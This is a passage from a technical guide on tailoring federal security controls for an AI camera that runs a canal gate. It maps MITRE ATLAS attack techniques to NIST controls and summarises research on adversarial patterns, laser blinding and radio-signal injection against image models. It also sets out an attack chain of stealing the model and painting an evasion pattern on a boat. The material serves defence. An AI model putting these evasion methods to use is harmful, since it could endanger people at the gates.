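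Agencies normally set control parameters after choosing compensating controls, but NIST allows the reverse order because the need for a compensating control can depend on a parameter's value. For example, the device's flash memory might be too small if the agency set the AU-4 parameter to require a year of logs on the device. The device might need no compensating control if it had to store logs only until the next successful transfer.

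Supplementation adds controls for threats or legal duties that the baseline does not address. For example, SC-40 (wireless link protection) is in none of the security baselines, but the detector depends on its radio for every alarm, so the agency has a reason to consider adding the control. NIST encourages agencies to choose additional controls from the catalogue whenever possible.

The final activity adds enough detail for engineers to build the control. SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. For the detector, the agency could specify one check of the firmware at startup and another of the entire 1,100 KB model. This detail may refine a control's scope or apply it differently to different parts, but it must not change the control's intent or wording. For example, an instruction to check the model "when time permits" would change the intent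 by making a required check optional.

### Limits on tailoring

Cost, schedule and performance can influence the choice of controls, but agencies may not remove controls arbitrarily. NIST expects them to base each decision on mission needs, a sound rationale and an explicit judgement of risk. They also have to account for every control in the chosen baseline. A plan for the gate detector that covered 286 of the 287 entries would be incomplete, even if the missing one plainly did not apply.

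An agency cannot tailor out a control that it needs to meet a law, regulation or policy. It can argue that the requirement does not apply to its system. For example, a rule for systems that hold medical records does not apply to a canal detector that holds none. The White House Office of Management and Budget can also prohibit agencies from tailoring particular controls.

The Defense Department warns its organizations that tailoring does not allow them to accept unmanageable risks or skip steps in the Risk Management Framework. Owners record deviations in the security plan. If a deviation leaves a risk unmitigated, they must track the risk in a plan of action and milestones, a list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them, until they close it.

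### Validated cryptography on a small device

The rule on legal requirements is hardest to follow for cryptography. The moderate baseline requires cryptography in several places, including SC-8(1) for transmitted data and SC-28(1) for stored data. Federal agencies must then use a cryptographic module validated under another mandatory standard, FIPS 140. A module is the hardware or software that performs the cryptography. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) explains that independent laboratories test each module and the program reviews the results before issuing a certificate.

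NIST treats data protected only by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, recently repeated the requirement for validated cryptography to vendors, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues RFI on Post-Quantum Cryptography Readiness*. Unvalidated encryption might still stop an attacker at the canal, but the agency would have no independent evidence that the code was sound, and a small mistake, such as predictable random numbers, can make a strong algorithm useless.

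FIPS 140 still applies when memory is short. A December 2007 note in NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003) refers to the removal of the waiver provision, so the canal agency cannot ask for an exception. It could avoid FIPS 140 by deciding that the radio link needs no cryptography, but it would then have to justify removing SC-8(1) from a link that carries commands to a gate.

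A small security chip with its own certificate is often the most practical option. NIST allows a manufacturer to embed a validated module in another product if the module is left unaltered. Engineers who strip unused functions from a validated software library to save flash on a small device may therefore invalidate their claim to its certificate. The certificate also specifies the version and, where relevant, the operating environment that the laboratory tested.

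A vendor's claim that its product is "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means only that the vendor believes the product meets the standard. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter with the certificate number and to compare the letter with the public listing. A product that contains a validated module may still use it incorrectly, for instance by receiving an authentication code and never checking it, so the canal agency has to test for that itself.

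A certificate may also cover less than a field device needs. NIST lists an active FIPS 140-3 certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library validated at Level 1, the lowest of four levels. The entry marks physical security and non-invasive security, which concerns side channels, as "N/A". Such a module could satisfy FIPS 140 and still leave the keys exposed to an attacker at the cabinet.

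NIST allowed agencies to use active FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems only until September 21, 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the move of their certificates to historical status on that date. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* still supports buying and using modules with historical certificates for existing systems, but a revoked certificate cannot serve as evidence of compliance.

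If the gate detector was in operation before the deadline, the agency can keep its FIPS 140-2 chip and buy spares. A detector designed now needs a FIPS 140-3 module. If the agency adds fifty gates in 2027, it should agree in writing with its authorizing official on whether the new gates extend the existing system or form a new one, because that determines which chips it may buy.

Validation can take a long time. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, came out in April 2025 with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and its certificate followed about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Product vendors then have to package and test the validated version themselves. Some embedded manufacturers do go through validation. In late November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* of modules still under test included one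 for a cockpit voice and flight data recorder.

Waiting for a certificate can delay the fix for a known flaw. FedRAMP, the government's authorization scheme for cloud services, acknowledges that the latest patched software may not be the latest validated software, so agencies cannot always meet the requirements for both patching and validation. The same conflict could arise with the detector on the canal bank if someone found a flaw in its validated module.

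The choice of algorithm also matters because a field device may run for 15 years. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST plans to deprecate public-key methods vulnerable to quantum computers after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A detector installed in 2027 could still be running when the method that checks signatures on its updates is disallowed. The radio link is easier because approved symmetric methods, in which both ends share a key, can stay in use if they offer at least 128 bits of security.

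### Not applicable, compensated or accepted

When a baseline control is absent from a device, the plan has to make clear whether the need for it is absent too. Three common labels make different claims:

| Label | What the agency claims | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The device has nothing for the control to govern | The fact that makes the control irrelevant |
| Compensated | The need exists, and something else meets it comparably well | Whether the replacement works |
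| Accepted risk | The need exists, and some of it remains unmet | The risk assessment and the official's acceptance |

SI-3 (malicious code protection) applies to the gate detector because malicious code could arrive in a false update. The detector cannot run antivirus software, the usual implementation, so an engineer could easily mislabel the control "not applicable" even though this hardware limit does not remove the need for protection.

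The agency could compensate with CM-14 (signed components), which blocks the installation of components without a recognized digital signature. That would stop an unsigned update, but not code that an attacker injected into RAM through a flaw in the running firmware. The authorizing official would have to accept the remaining risk or demand another control. If the agency instead labeled the original control "not applicable", the official would never be asked to make that decision, and assessors would have little reason to test how the device handles a fake update.

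The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, a federal agency that had suffered a major data breach, found this kind of error when auditing how the agency authorized its systems. The security plan for the agency's main network failed to address several relevant controls properly and labelled them "not applicable" (ClearanceJobs, 2017). The auditors also found that weak testing had probably kept assessors from identifying vulnerabilities. They did not attribute this to the labels, though a wrong label can hide the same flaw as a weak test.

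"Compensated" can also mislead, because a written rule against opening the cabinet does not protect it as well as a sensor that detects when it is opened. If the agency removes SC-4 under the downgrade rule, the plan should cite that rule rather than call the control "not applicable", because the detector's programs still share RAM.

Accepting a risk should be a deliberate act by someone with the authority to do it. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency uses a Risk-Based Decision document to support the conclusion that it can accept a risk without corrective action. The authorizing official must also state in writing that they understand what the acceptance implies. Accepting a risk does not override a legal duty. If the canal agency used unvalidated encryption while it waited for a certified chip, it should use its plan to list the requirement as unmet, assess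 the link as plaintext and set a date for the replacement.

### Documenting a decision

NIST requires agencies to record tailoring decisions and their risk-based justification in the system's security and privacy plans. The responsible officials approve the reasons for removing controls when they approve those plans. An agency with several hundred similar gates can make most decisions once for all of them and record only the differences at each site.

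NIST does not prescribe a form for each entry. A useful entry for SI-3 on the gate detector might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-3, malicious code protection |
| Status | Compensated, with a remaining risk to accept |
| Reason | Available antivirus software needs more RAM than the device has |
| Replacement | CM-14: the device installs only firmware and models with a valid agency signature |
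| Cryptography | FIPS 140-3 module, with its certificate number and version |
| Evidence | The device refused an altered firmware file and an altered model |
| Remaining risk | An attacker could inject code into RAM through a flaw in the running firmware |
| Decision | Name of the authorizing official, date and period of acceptance |
| Reopen if | The agency changes the processor, the radio software or the update method |

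The last field matters because a decision can stay in the plan after the reason for it is gone. If the agency later replaced the chip with a Linux board, a shortage of RAM might no longer justify leaving out a malware scanner.

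## From ATLAS attack techniques to controls

So far, the canal agency has tailored its baseline by looking at the device: what it contains, what it can run and how much harm a failure could do. The risk assessment behind those decisions also needs a list of attacks, and ATLAS supplies one for AI systems. The agency can work from ATLAS techniques to controls in four steps:

1. List the device's assets, which an attacker might steal, alter or disable, and its interfaces, through which an attacker could reach them.
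2. Go through ATLAS and keep the techniques that can reach an asset through one of those interfaces.
3. Map each remaining technique to controls that would prevent the attack, reveal it or limit the damage.
4. Compare those controls with the tailored baseline.

If a control is already in the baseline, the agency now has another reason to keep it. If the agency removed or weakened the control earlier, it has to reopen that decision. If the control was never in the baseline, the agency considers adding it. Some controls belong to a different system, such as the computers where the agency trains its model, and go into that system's plan instead.

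### Assets and interfaces at the canal

Here we also assume that the agency trains the gate detector's model at its office, starting from a public model, and that the detector does not learn in the field.

| Interface | Who can reach it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's view | Anyone on the bank or in a boat | The images, and through them the gate's decisions |
| Radio link | Anyone in range with a suitable transmitter | Commands, alarms and updates |
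| Service port | Anyone who opens the cabinet | Settings, logs and possibly RAM |
| Circuit board | Anyone who opens the cabinet and has tools and time | Firmware, model and keys |
| Update files | Agency staff and software suppliers | The next firmware and the next model |
| Training computers | Agency staff, contractors and suppliers of images | The next model |

Engineers who survey only the cabinet will miss the last two interfaces, because both are at an office miles from the canal.

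### Eight techniques that reach the detector

The table below shows how the agency might map eight ATLAS techniques. The choice of controls is part of the invented example.

| Technique | What could happen | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical environment access (AML.T0041) | Somebody stages a scene or moves the camera | PE-6, SR-9 | Keep PE-6, consider adding SR-9 |
| Full model access (AML.T0044) | A thief copies the model | AC-3, SC-4, SC-28(1) | Keep AC-3 and SC-28(1), reconsider SC-4 |
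| Verify attack (AML.T0042) | The thief tests patterns on the copy at home | None on the device | Rely on the controls against theft |
| Evade AI model (AML.T0015) | The model misses a boat with a painted pattern | SI-10, CP-12 | Keep both |
| Manipulate AI model (AML.T0018) | Somebody rewrites the model in flash | SI-7, CM-14 | Keep SI-7, and CM-14 as the replacement for SI-3 |
| AI supply chain compromise (AML.T0010) | A downloaded model contains a hidden flaw | SR-3, SR-4, SR-11 | Keep SR-3 and SR-11, consider adding SR-4 |
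| Training data poisoning (AML.T0020) | A contractor labels pictures of swimmers as empty water | AC-3, SI-10, SR-4 | Put them in the training system's plan |
| Denial of AI service (AML.T0029) | Junk radio traffic crowds out the alarms | SC-5 | Keep it and apply it to the radio |

An attacker can gain physical environment access without breaking in, because the camera films a public stretch of water. SR-9 (tamper resistance and detection) could reveal that somebody had turned the camera, but no control can keep people out of its view. The controls against evasion therefore have to work after the image reaches the device.

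The entry for verifying an attack matters more for an agency with several hundred gates than for one with a single gate. MITRE notes that an attacker can test an attack once and then use it on many edge devices that run copies of the same model. Testing on a stolen copy leaves almost nothing for the agency to detect. A thief who steals the model from the most remote cabinet can use it to prepare an attack on the busiest gate, so the agency should assess the theft of a model as a risk to all its gates.

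Manipulating the model and poisoning its training data can both produce a detector that fails to detect swimmers, but they need different controls. If an attacker rewrites the model in flash, an SI-7 integrity check will detect the change. If an attacker poisons the training images, the agency will build, sign and install the faulty model itself, and every check on the device will pass. MITRE notes that the bad behaviour can persist in the trained model after the poisoned data is gone. The agency therefore has to protect the images before training and test the trained model.

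A supply chain attack can come through software, data, hardware or a ready-made model. According to MITRE, loading a model often runs code saved in the model file, and some file formats let an attacker hide malicious commands there. At this agency, the first computer at risk would probably be the one where an engineer opens the downloaded model. SR-4 (provenance) would require a record of where the model came from and who changed it.

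The detector's 1 kbit/s radio link is easy to fill, so an attacker could use it for denial of service and block an alarm. The attacker cannot flood the detector with pictures, as they might a public AI service, because its own camera supplies one every 100 ms. They might also try to create a scene that takes the model unusually long to process, which could make the detector miss its deadlines.

### Language-model and agent techniques

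The platform labels in ATLAS rule out many techniques at once. For example, MITRE assigns poisoned agent tools (AML.T0011.002) only to Agentic AI, and changes to the logic that builds a model's prompt (AML.T0018.003) to Generative AI and Agentic AI. Neither can affect a small model that takes in an image and returns a score. Such a model is also not susceptible to prompt injection (AML.T0051), in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, or to jailbreaks (AML.T0054), which use carefully worded input to get around a language model's restrictions.

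However, the agency should consider techniques labelled only Enterprise, which covers ordinary attacks on computers, as well as those labelled Predictive AI. For example, the use of stolen login details (AML.T0012) and the collection of files from a local system (AML.T0037) could both happen through the detector's service port.

Some techniques labeled Predictive AI cannot work against the detector. Cost harvesting (AML.T0034) raises the bill for an AI service, but the agency pays nothing per image. Extracting a model through its query interface (AML.T0024.002) requires collecting the answers to many queries, and the detector has no query interface. Someone on the bank could stage scenes and watch whether the gate stops, but would learn only one yes or no from each gate movement.

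The agency should record these exclusions with the facts behind them, because a change in the system could bring the techniques back:

- If a new model can also read text in the scene, somebody could put instructions for it on the side of a boat.
- If a language model at headquarters summarizes the detector's logs, an attacker who can get text into a log could try prompt injection there.
- If an AI agent schedules updates or moves gates, poisoned tools and excessive permissions become relevant.
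- If engineers use AI agents to write the firmware, compromised agent tools (AML.T0010.005) become a threat to the development computers, even though the detector itself has not changed.

### How SAFE-AI is put together

The agency can build its mapping on an existing one. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework, maps 40 AI threats and concerns to SP 800-53 controls. For each threat, it lists at least one related technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK and includes a note on the residual risk. The framework covers three steps of the Risk Management Framework (Prepare, Select and Assess) and leaves the other four largely unchanged.

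It divides a system into four elements and lists controls separately for each:

| Element | What it covers | On the gate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infrastructure, network, computing and storage | Cabinet, chip, memory and radio |
| AI Platform | Application software, AI software and operating system | Firmware |
| AI Model | The program and algorithms that turn input into output | The 1,100 KB model |
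| AI Data | Data for training and tuning | Training images at the office |

This division is useful because the same control can require different work for different elements. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) might limit both what a technician can do through the service port and which contractors can relabel training images. But the division fits the detector imperfectly, because AI Data includes only training and tuning data. The live camera images, the input most exposed to strangers, have no obvious place among the four elements.

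Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls and enhancements that AI may affect, and recommend that security plans for AI systems include them. They also show which baselines contain each one. A count of their list gives these totals:

| Where the control appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Moderate baseline | 74 |
| High baseline only | 7 |
| No security baseline | 15 |
| Program Management family | 4 |

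The four Program Management controls are separate because NIST keeps that family outside the baselines and expects organizations to apply it regardless of baseline. Kressel and colleagues mark them as part of all three baselines, so a reader who relies on their column would count 78 controls in the moderate baseline instead of 74.

Either way, the canal agency started with about three-quarters of the listed controls. For a moderate-impact system, SAFE-AI is therefore most useful for identifying controls that an agency should hesitate to remove. It also lists 22 controls that the agency could add from the high baseline or from outside the baselines. SR-9, SC-24 (fail in known state) and CM-14 (signed components) all suit the detector. SA-9(8), which restricts an outside provider's processing and storage to US territory, has no obvious use on a device that does its processing in a cabinet.

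### What SAFE-AI recommends for protecting a model

Three of the threats concern the model directly:

| Threat | Environment | AI Platform | AI Model | AI Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of models | AC-3, AC-6, CM-7, SC-37 | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, CM-5 | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, AU-3, CM-5, CM-7, SC-24, SI-20 | AC-6 |
| Model poisoning | none | none | SR-3 | none |
| Model exposure | AC-3, AC-6, AC-20, AC-24, CM-7, SC-4, SC-8, SC-28, SC-39 | AC-3, AC-6, AC-20, AC-24, AU-2, CM-5, SC-4, SC-8, SC-39 | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AC-20, AU-2, AU-3, CM-5, CM-7, SC-4, SC-12, SC-28, SI-20 | AC-3, AC-6, AC-20, SC-4, SC-8, SC-28 |

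"Loss of models" means that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. Most of the controls limit who can change the model and keep a record of changes. Kressel and colleagues warn that tampering could still go unnoticed, but they do not list SI-7, which detects unauthorized changes, under this threat. They list it under backdoors and the disclosure of sensitive information. If the canal agency read only the entry with the closest name, it would miss SI-7, the control that protects the model in flash.

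The entry for model poisoning has a similar gap. It lists only SR-3 (supply chain controls and processes), while the accompanying text describes changes to code, parameters, training data and the goal the model learns to meet. The text also recommends access controls, continuous testing and a record of normal performance, but an agency has to translate that advice into specific controls itself. The separate entry for data poisoning helps by adding several controls on the flow and checking of data, including SC-8 and SI-10.

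Model exposure has the longest entry, with 15 different controls across the four elements. The moderate baseline includes all but AC-24 (access control decisions) and SI-20 (tainting). Tainting means planting something in data that will later show whether anybody has taken it. A hidden marker in the model might help the agency prove that a copy came from its detector, but only after the model had been stolen.

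The framework fits office systems better than field devices. Kressel and colleagues illustrate one threat with Google's document-reading service, and their note on evasion mentions Internal Revenue Service tax forms that reach a model without human review. They list SI-10 (input validation), AC-2(12) and AC-4(15) as controls against evasion. AC-2(12) monitors accounts for unusual use, so it might catch someone who submits hundreds of altered forms, but not someone who paints a boat, because that person has no account to monitor. SI-10 is the most promising of the three for the canal.

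### How the Defense Department and NIST map the same threats

The DoD guide groups its threats by phase (design, development, deployment and monitoring) and follows each group with a single list of controls. The deployment phase has 23 threats and about 120 controls and enhancements, but the guide does not show which controls counter which threats. An engineer who wants to counter evasion has to work out which controls apply from their names.

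The guide separates controls for the AI model from controls for the infrastructure beneath it. This division suits the gate detector because the agency can ask whether the firmware has to provide each control, the model has to meet it, or both.

The division by phase works less well at the canal. DoD names physical environment access as a deployment threat, but its deployment list has only two physical controls, PE-2 (physical access authorizations) and PE-10 (emergency shutoff). PE-3 (physical access control), PE-6 (monitoring physical access) and SI-7 appear only in the development list. This split might suit a model trained in a laboratory and run in a guarded data centre, but the detector becomes much easier to reach once it leaves the laboratory. DoD calls the tables a starting point, and the canal agency should apply controls from both lists to the deployed device.

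NIST works in the other direction. In its January 2026 outline, it starts with a control and notes which attacks from its own taxonomy, AI 100-2, are relevant. Turning that mapping around allows a comparison with SAFE-AI:

| Attack | SAFE-AI | NIST's worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | AC-2(12), AC-4(15), SI-10 | CM-4, SA-11(2), SA-15(1), SA-15(8) |
| Theft of the model | 15 controls, including AC-3, SC-4 and SC-28 | SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-4(2) |
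| Model poisoning | SR-3 | AC-6, CM-2, RA-5, SA-11(2), SI-3(8) |

The two mappings have no controls in common for any of these attacks, partly because NIST has worked out only 11 examples. Its longer list of candidates includes AC-3, SC-28 and SI-10, but does not yet connect them to attacks. The mappings also focus on different stages. Against evasion, NIST's examples mostly concern development, such as threat modelling (SA-11(2)) and setting quality standards that a model must meet before release (SA-15(1)), while the SAFE-AI controls act when the input arrives.

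The canal agency could reasonably use both, by requiring a minimum detection rate on deliberately altered pictures before it releases a model and by having the device check each image for signs that something is wrong. But the lack of overlap suggests that neither mapping is complete.

### Why SC-4 may have to return

The detector's low confidentiality rating gave the agency a reason to consider removing SC-4, but the main reason to keep it was that the radio keys were in RAM. The risk of model theft is another reason to keep it, because a stolen model can help an attacker make the gate close on a boat.

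An attacker could combine several ATLAS techniques to do this:

1. Copy the model from one detector (AML.T0044).
2. Use the copy to calculate a pattern that makes the model miss a boat (AML.T0043.000).
3. Check that the pattern works on the copy (AML.T0042).
4. Paint the pattern on a boat and bring it to a gate (AML.T0041 and AML.T0015).

According to MITRE, patterns made with full access to a model are the most effective kind against that model. The attack begins with a loss of confidentiality, which the agency rated low, and ends with a false result, which is a loss of integrity, rated moderate. In its guidance on SC-7(10), NIST also warns that stolen information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks on it.

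Kressel and colleagues list SC-4 against model exposure for all four elements. AC-3, AC-6 and AC-20 are the only other controls listed for all four. DoD recommends SC-4 for both the model and the infrastructure layer, during development and deployment. NIST's outline omits SC-4, but the agency should not treat that as permission to remove it, because the outline assumes the moderate baseline.

These recommendations do not show how much SC-4 would help on this device. If the model sits unencrypted in flash, a thief can copy it from there without reading the RAM, so SC-4 protects the model very little. SC-4 becomes more important once the agency encrypts the flash under SC-28(1), because the processor then has to decrypt each piece before using it, which leaves readable pieces in RAM.

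Suppose the detector loads the model into RAM in pieces of up to 64 KB. It loads all 18 pieces for every image, ten times a second. Anyone with a diagnostic session that could read that part of RAM would soon have the whole model. Overwriting each piece after use would take 281,600 four-byte writes per image and would still leave the current piece exposed.

A less demanding solution is to treat diagnosis as a separate mode. Before a diagnostic session opens, the device could put the gate under manual control, stop the model and clear the 64 KB buffer once, which takes 16,384 writes. The agency could then keep SC-4 but modify it to cover the keys and the model and leave out the camera images, since anyone on the bank can see the same scene.

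Despite reasonable objections, the case for keeping the modified SC-4 to protect the model is stronger, because the agency trained the public model further and clearing the buffer takes little effort. If the agency had used the public model without further training, a thief could simply download it, and SC-4 would need to cover only the keys. SC-4 also cannot prevent black-box transfer (AML.T0043.002), in which an attacker trains a similar model and hopes that a pattern made for it also works on the detector. But an attacker without a copy of the agency's model has to do more work and is less certain to succeed.

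### When the model has to run on the device

The canal agency cannot follow MITRE's advice in AML.M0017 to serve models from the cloud, because its radio link is too slow. Doing so would prevent a thief from copying the model from the cabinet, but the painted boat would still be a problem because the camera would send the same misleading picture to the server.

The agency should record in the security plan why it rejected the mitigation, so it can reconsider if the canal gets a faster connection. DoD accepts edge computing as one of five ordinary ways to deploy AI, alongside on-premises hardware, cloud computing, hybrid cloud and weapons systems. It asks organizations to put evidence from the model's security assessment in the same authorization package as the evidence for the device.

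A designer can still recover some of what the cloud would have provided:

- **Store less on the device.** The detector does not need training images, design notes or readable names for the objects it detects. MITRE notes that attackers can learn what a model detects from a configuration file or documentation (AML.T0013).
- **Make copying harder.** Engineers can encrypt the model, keep the key in a separate chip and disable the port that they used to program the processor.
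- **Reduce the value of one copy.** The agency could train a different model for each group of gates. A pattern might still work on more than one, and the agency would have to test every model separately.
- **Use the server for checks.** A 96 by 96 greyscale image every hour would take up about 2% of the radio link's time. A larger model at headquarters could examine it for mistakes.

Kressel and colleagues suggest similar spot checks for manipulated documents. At the canal, a five-minute attack would probably fall between two hourly images. Sending the image from each gate closing would be more useful, although the result would still arrive too late to stop that closing.

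The agency also has to consider the case where all these measures fail and an attacker has the model. CP-12's safe mode may not help, because a well-made pattern gives the device no sign that anything is wrong, but the mechanical clutch would still limit the gate's force.

### Hardware attacks that the AI mappings miss

Besides copying files or staging a scene, an attacker at the cabinet might recover a key through a side-channel attack. Briefly disturbing the power supply might also make the processor skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects a model with a bad signature. That fault could defeat both SI-7 and CM-14, even if engineers had implemented them correctly.

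The AI mappings offer little help with such attacks. Neither the 40 threats in SAFE-AI nor the 23 deployment threats in the Defense Department's guide include side channels or induced faults. For physical breaches, SAFE-AI recommends only SR-9, although it acknowledges that sensors in the field are harder to protect than a host computer. Its entry for attacks on the power supply covers interruptions to long training runs and lists only PE-11 (emergency power). The physical access technique in ATLAS does not fill this gap, because it concerns access to the place where a system collects data, not to the system's circuits.

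Two other MITRE catalogues do cover the hardware. EMB3D is a threat model for embedded devices that organizes threats by device property. An engineer who notes that the detector has a programming port, a memory chip and a radio can look up the threats to each. The threats in EMB3D include power analysis and induced faults. EMB3D maps its mitigations to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for industrial components, so the canal agency would still have to find the corresponding SP 800-53 controls.

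The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix (ESTM) looks more like ATLAS. It organizes attacks on hardware and firmware by the attacker's goals, which makes it easier to trace an attack from first access to final damage. An agency could use ESTM to trace a theft from the opening of the cabinet to the decryption of the model, then use ATLAS to trace what the thief does next.

### How far to trust a mapping

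The mapping between threats and controls is many-to-many. Kressel and colleagues list AC-6 under 10 of their 40 threats and SR-3 under six. The agency should therefore search the mapping by control before it removes one. If it dropped SR-3 after reading only the entry on model poisoning, it would overlook five other threats, four of them unrelated to that entry's name.

None of the three mappings measures how well its controls work, so a long list of controls does not show that a threat is under control. SAFE-AI comes closest with its notes on residual risk, but these are qualitative. For evasion, Kressel and colleagues say only that carefully crafted input is difficult to prevent. The agency has to test the detector to find out whether SI-10 would stop nine painted patterns in ten or only one.

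Mappings also go out of date. Kressel and colleagues published theirs in April 2025, when ATLAS had 14 tactics; it now has 16. The agency has to examine entries added since then itself, even if few of them concern a small image classifier.

Software can do part of that work. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a structured data file with a label, a date and an identifier for each technique, and NIST plans to release its finished overlays in several data formats. A script could compare each new release with the last one and flag any technique whose related controls the agency has removed. The script would have to handle different formats for control identifiers, because Kressel and colleagues write AC-2(12) as AC-02-12 so that their lists sort correctly.

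Deciding whether an attacker can use a technique against a particular device is harder to automate. A script that relied only on the Predictive AI label would keep cost harvesting, even though it cannot harm the detector, and would discard a real threat, the use of stolen login details. An engineer who knows the cabinet, the service port and the radio has to make that decision.

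## Controls against manipulated sensor input

The painted boat is still the canal agency's hardest problem because the two controls mapped to it, SI-10 (Information Input Validation) and CP-12 (Safe Mode), work only if the device detects something wrong with the image.

### What SI-10 checks

SI-10 requires a system to check the validity of the inputs the organization names. NIST gives character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values as examples of what to check. These checks work when bad input breaks a rule. A database command in a date field has the wrong format, and a water depth of minus 40 metres is out of range.

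Checks on length and value range do not detect misleading images. Suppose the gate detector's camera delivers greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels. A valid image is then 9,216 bytes long, and each byte has a value from 0 to 255. A byte cannot hold any other value, so every image of the right length passes, including one of a boat with a painted pattern.

NIST lists two enhancements of SI-10 as candidates for its predictive AI overlay, but neither solves the problem of manipulated sensor input. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, but the camera is already a trusted source, so manipulated images can still come through it. SI-10(3) requires a system to behave predictably when it receives invalid input, so it helps only after some other check has rejected the image.

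The agency can make SI-10 more effective by specifying checks on the image's content. The device could reject an image if most pixels are at 255, if there is almost no contrast or if the image is identical to the previous one. These checks take only a few operations per pixel and would detect a dazzled camera, a covered lens or a frozen image, but they would not detect the painted boat.

### Changes to the scene and signals injected into the sensor

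An attacker can manipulate a sensor's input in two ways. One is to change the scene, for example with a printed pattern, so that the model misreads what a properly working camera records. This is called a physical adversarial example. The other is to inject a signal, such as light, sound or radio waves, that makes the sensor itself produce a false reading. MITRE ATLAS covers tools for both in a single entry, *Physical Countermeasures* (AML.T0008.003), but the two attacks call for different defences. For example, training a model on images of painted objects does not help when a laser has turned the whole image white, and shielding a cable does not stop the model from misreading a painted object.

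*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, covers injected signals but not physical adversarial examples, because those do not exploit a weakness in the sensor. It describes two kinds of weakness. A sensor may respond to the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency, as when a laser overwhelms a camera. It may also respond to a different kind of energy, as when a camera's cable picks up radio waves or sound shakes a motion sensor. Sound can disturb a camera whose stabilizer relies on a motion sensor, but it should have little effect on a camera bolted to a wall.

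The review also rates how practical the attacks are:

- **Lasers.** A hand-held device costing less than $100 can blind an optical sensor from more than 10 metres away, although keeping the beam on a distant lens often takes a fixed mount.
- **Radio waves.** The attacker usually has to be very close, find the right frequency first and bring bulky equipment, which can cost more than $10,000.
- **Interference through cables.** A signal sent along a power or ground line can travel much farther. The solar-powered gate detector avoids most of this risk unless it shares a supply with the gate's motor.

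Designers sometimes rely on other features of a system to absorb false readings. Xiao and colleagues examine three such features and find that none gives complete protection. A controller that constantly corrects itself can tolerate brief noise, but it will also try to correct errors that do not exist. Combining several sensors fails if the attacker targets the one that dominates the result. AI models can ignore some noise, but an attacker can tune the injected signal to exploit the model's weaknesses.

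### How well physical attacks work

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, printed patterns on transparent film and projected them onto traffic signs with an infrared lamp. People cannot see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. The equipment cost less than $50. The team tried ten patterns for each of five kinds of error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. Most tests used an inexpensive Raspberry Pi camera. With the camera a few metres from the sign, every pattern worked indoors and 80% to 100% worked outdoors. In a further outdoor test, which aimed to have a yield sign read as a priority sign, the success rate was 70%.

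These results may not hold for the canal in bright daylight. Both sites had about 1,000 lux on the sign, far dimmer than a sunny day, and the attack weakened in the team's simulations as daylight increased. An attacker would therefore do best at dusk. An infrared filter would block much of the projected pattern, but it would also make the camera perform worse at night.

Commercial products have proved harder to fool than researchers' own models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial car models past stop signs and speed limit signs bearing printed patterns, at 5 mph and in 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and the public model used to design the pattern, three times each. Two combinations worked in all three trials, both against the same car's stop sign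 detection, and the other 28 never worked.

The 28 failures are little reassurance for the canal agency, because the researchers had no access to the cars' models. They had to design their patterns on public models, which is harder than working from a stolen copy. The two successes also show that an attack that works on a product may work reliably.

Printed patterns can hide people as well as signs. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), volunteers wore a 24 cm printed square at 0.5 to 1.5 metres from a camera, with 20 trials for each of nine combinations of distance and angle. The attack worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, with the person facing the camera. A canal camera would normally be farther away, which probably helps the defender. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and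 colleagues, 2025) reports that average precision, a score that falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones, rose from 60% to 85% on people with printed patterns as the distance grew to nine metres. But a boat has room for a much larger pattern, so the agency cannot rely on distance alone.

*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a camera connected to a Raspberry Pi. The researchers held an antenna about 5 cm from the connecting cable and used a 3-watt amplifier to send an 84.68 MHz signal. The signal put coloured bands across the picture. They then filmed 93 street scenes from a screen and tested six object-detection models. Four small models suited to embedded hardware found 71% to 77% of the labelled objects without the interference and 51% to 61% with it. The two larger models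 lost less than 5 percentage points.

At the canal, an attacker would have to reach the camera's cable to interfere with its signal. Integrity checks under SI-7 would not detect the interference, just as they would not detect a boat painted to fool the system. A short, shielded cable is a better defence.

### Adversarial training

Developers can use adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images, with correct labels, to a model's training set. No control in SP 800-53 requires this. The closest is SA-15(1), which is also the basis for the proposed minimum detection rate on altered images. NIST mentions resilience against known attacks as a possible benchmark under this control, and developers could use adversarial training to meet it.

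In a digital test by Zimmer and colleagues, adversarial training cut the success rate of infrared patterns from 95% to 63% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary signs. This would slow, but not stop, an attacker with a stolen copy of the model. Adversarial training mainly prepares a model for attacks that its developers thought to include in training.

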